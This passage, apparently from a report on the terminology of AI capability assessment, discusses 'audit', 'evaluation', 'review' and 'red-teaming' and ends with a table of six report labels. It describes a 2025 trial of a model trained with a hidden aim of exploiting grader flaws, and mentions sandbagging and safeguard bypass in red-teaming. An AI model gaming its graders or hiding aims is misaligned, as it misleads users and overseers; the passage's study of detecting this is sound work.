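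Audits can also change the organisations they examine. A case study of Power's research, prepared for Britain's national assessment of university research (REF), describes how organisations reshaped themselves so that auditors could measure them. "Value for money" audits were meant to show whether public policies worked, but tended to focus on costs and measurable outputs. Similarly, an AI developer might run the same 40 tasks before every release because an auditor can easily confirm that it did, even though two specialists would learn more about the model if they spent a week testing it however they chose.

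Power's argument doesn't really support restricting the word "audit", though people who want to restrict it often find the argument useful. Power was criticising audits by professionals, with standards and signed reports. Reserving the word for that kind of work might make it even more reassuring to readers. Power's argument better supports requiring any reassuring label to come with a plain statement of what the work could not have detected.

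Accountants have discussed the "expectation gap" between the public and auditors since the 1970s. In a 1993 study, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter used surveys in New Zealand to divide the gap into three parts. About a third came from unreasonable expectations, half from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that no standard required, and the remaining sixth from auditors who did their existing duties badly.

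All three parts have equivalents in AI evaluation. It is unreasonable to expect an evaluator to prove that a model will never help a criminal. A check for sandbagging is a reasonable expectation, but no binding standard requires one. An evaluator who misses that half the attempts crashed has done the job badly. A more modest label would help mostly with the unreasonable expectations, since it can't make up for missing standards or careless work.

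### Does the label change what readers believe?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "audit" makes readers trust an AI report more than it deserves. Some indirect evidence suggests it might. One news report wrongly called California's two 2026 laws "audit requirements", but the reporter may have misread the laws rather than been misled by the word. Research on the expectation gap is about company accounts, and readers may expect something different of an AI audit.

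Experts seem to judge auditors by more than their titles. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in the field to name the best auditors, everyone named more than once had published at least one audit. Publishing was unusual, since only four of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process provided any results. However, a hospital's purchasing manager may see only the auditor's title and a one-page summary.

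A cheap experiment could test how much the word "audit" affects readers. Researchers could give 400 purchasing managers the same capability report, with "audit" on half the covers and "evaluation" on the rest, and ask whether its author had concluded that the model was safe. If 45 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second said yes, the choice of word would account for about 15 percentage points. The 30 per cent would also be a concern, because those readers would have misunderstood a report labelled "evaluation".

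Until someone runs such an experiment, the best guide is probably the harm that choosing the wrong word would do. Readers who take "audit" in the accountants' sense may skip checks of their own, whereas an evaluator who writes "evaluation" when "audit" would have been harmless loses only a little prestige. For capability reports, it therefore seems better to use "audit" only in its narrow sense.

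Other fields can keep using the word "audit". Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that "algorithmic audit", though a loose term, is still closely connected to social scientists' audit studies. A researcher in that tradition can write "audit study", and an employer in New York can write "bias audit under Local Law 144", so that readers know which meaning is intended.

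### What organisations call their work

Many organisations that do or commission capability evaluations avoid the word "audit". The Frontier Model Forum, for example, calls outside work "third-party assessment" and treats auditing as separate. It acknowledged that other industries already have standards for third-party testing, and planned to align its terms with theirs in a later publication. Brundage and colleagues, who want frontier AI audits, use "evaluation" for measurement and reserve "auditing" for something more demanding.

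The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" for any work in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. The broad term is convenient in a policy debate about all these activities, but less helpful in the title of a report, where readers need to know which one was done. A neutral name also doesn't guarantee good work. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

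Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use "audit" for dangerous capabilities in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They propose that developers set up internal audit departments that would report directly to the board and audit at three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as access controls) and the company's governance (such as who can stop a release). In a "model-level audit", the auditors would examine the model's behaviour and hidden abilities, and check whether the company's capability evaluations reflect how the model really behaves.

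This description seems to combine two jobs. Internal auditors are auditing their colleagues' work when they check whether a hacking evaluation was valid, but they are doing an evaluation when they run the hacking tasks themselves. Gomez and colleagues seem to recognise the difference elsewhere, since they call the work that developers commission from METR and Apollo Research "external evaluations". They also consider model-level audits the most direct source of information about dangerous capabilities and the quickest to go out of date.

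If a system card states that "an internal audit found the model below the threshold", readers should ask whether the auditors tested the model or checked someone else's test, and whether they reported to the board. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* warns that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". The risk is greater when readers outside the company see one sentence from a report that only the board has read in full.

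### Alignment auditing

Some AI researchers use "alignment auditing" for another activity, the search for hidden aims that a model acquired in training. The investigators may have no idea what they will find. They question the model, put it in tempting situations, look through its training data and examine its internal activity.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers and several colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to have a hidden aim. The aim was to score well with the software that grades answers during training by exploiting its known flaws, even when this made the answers worse for users. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the aim, and three found it. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it.

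The trial is valuable because it begins to measure how often investigators miss something, which capability evaluators rarely know about their own methods. But four teams are too few to establish a rate. Three of the four succeeded, which would be consistent with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent even if all four had had the same access. An aim that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

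Alignment auditing is much more like a fraud investigation than an audit of a company's accounts. In a fraud investigation, an accountant looks for wrongdoing and reports the findings without giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Programmers call a search for flaws in software a "security audit", so the name "alignment audit" probably sounds natural to the people who do this work. The name does little harm in a technical paper, but an insurer who read that a model had "passed an alignment audit" might think someone had established that it had no hidden aims, when the investigators had only failed to find any. Järviniemi and colleagues called their study of Claude Mythos 5 an "alignment investigation", which is a better name for a report that outsiders will use.

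### Why a fixed test is not red-teaming

Evaluators who avoid the word "audit" sometimes choose "red-teaming", especially for tests that involve hacking or weapons. This can confuse readers about who is attacking whom. In a hacking evaluation, the model attacks a computer, while in red-teaming, people (or other AI systems) attack the model.

The methods differ too. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls red-teaming "adversarial testing", describes it as an active search for ways to break safety measures. It says this search can reveal weaknesses that tests agreed in advance would miss, but that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity.

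Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 forbidden requests in fixed wording and counts an answer as a failure if it contains anything from a list of dangerous details. The model fails on six requests, or 3 per cent. Calling this red-teaming would make the result sound stronger than it is, because nobody rephrased a request after a refusal, as a real attacker would. It would also hide the test's main advantage, that another evaluator could send the same requests to a different model and compare the two.

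The opposite mistake is to turn the results of red-teaming into a rate. Suppose a tester fails 39 times and finds a trick that works on the 40th attempt. If the tester stops there, the success rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. If the tester uses the trick another 60 times and it always works, the rate is 61 per cent. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, so the useful finding is the trick, and neither percentage measures the model's safety.

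Red-teaming can lead to an evaluation. A developer might collect 11 tricks from a red-teaming exercise, then evaluate its next model by trying all of them under a fixed scoring rule. If the developer has trained the new model to resist those 11 tricks, a perfect score shows that the training worked on them, but not that a good red-teamer would fail to find a twelfth.

### Six labels for a report

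Many reports combine several kinds of work. An outside evaluator might run 40 fixed tasks, spend a week attacking the safeguards and then comment on the developer's own risk report. Labeling each part separately would be clearer than choosing the most impressive name for the whole.

Accountants use "review" for work that gives limited assurance, but METR states no level of assurance in its reviews. The table uses METR's broader meaning, so anyone who calls a report a "review" should say whether it gives assurance. The figures in the sample sentences are invented.

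| Label | What must be true before you use it | What the reader may infer | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | You measured the model with a stated method and scoring rule, and you describe the version, tools and number of attempts | The model performed this way under these conditions; not that the result is acceptable | "The model solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks with the tools listed below. We do not conclude that it is safe to release." |
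| Red-teaming | The testers searched freely for failures and could change their approach as they learned | The failures you describe are real; not that there are no others | "Six testers spent 120 hours attacking the safeguards and found 11 ways past them. Other testers might find more." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The client agreed to a list of procedures and accepted that they suited its purpose; you carried them out and reported every finding | You did what the list required; not that the list was long enough or that the results are good | "We reran the eight tests in the appendix and obtained the scores shown. We give no assurance conclusion." |
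| Review | You examined someone else's claim and its evidence, and you state what you saw and whether you agree | An outsider checked the reasoning; not that the outsider tested the model, unless you say so | "We read the unredacted risk report and agree that the stated risk is low. We did not test the model and give no assurance under ISAE 3000." |
| Compliance audit | You are independent, had suitable criteria and enough evidence, and give a conclusion under a named standard with a stated level of assurance | The company met those criteria during the stated period; not that the criteria were strict | "In our opinion, the developer complied in all material respects with version 2 of its safety framework from January to June 2027." |
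| Certification | An independent certification body checked a defined product, process or system against published requirements, and the certificate states its scope and expiry date | Whatever the certificate covers met the requirements when the body checked it; not that everything the company makes did | "The procedures for developing our coding assistant meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate expires on 30 June 2029 and does not cover the model's abilities." |
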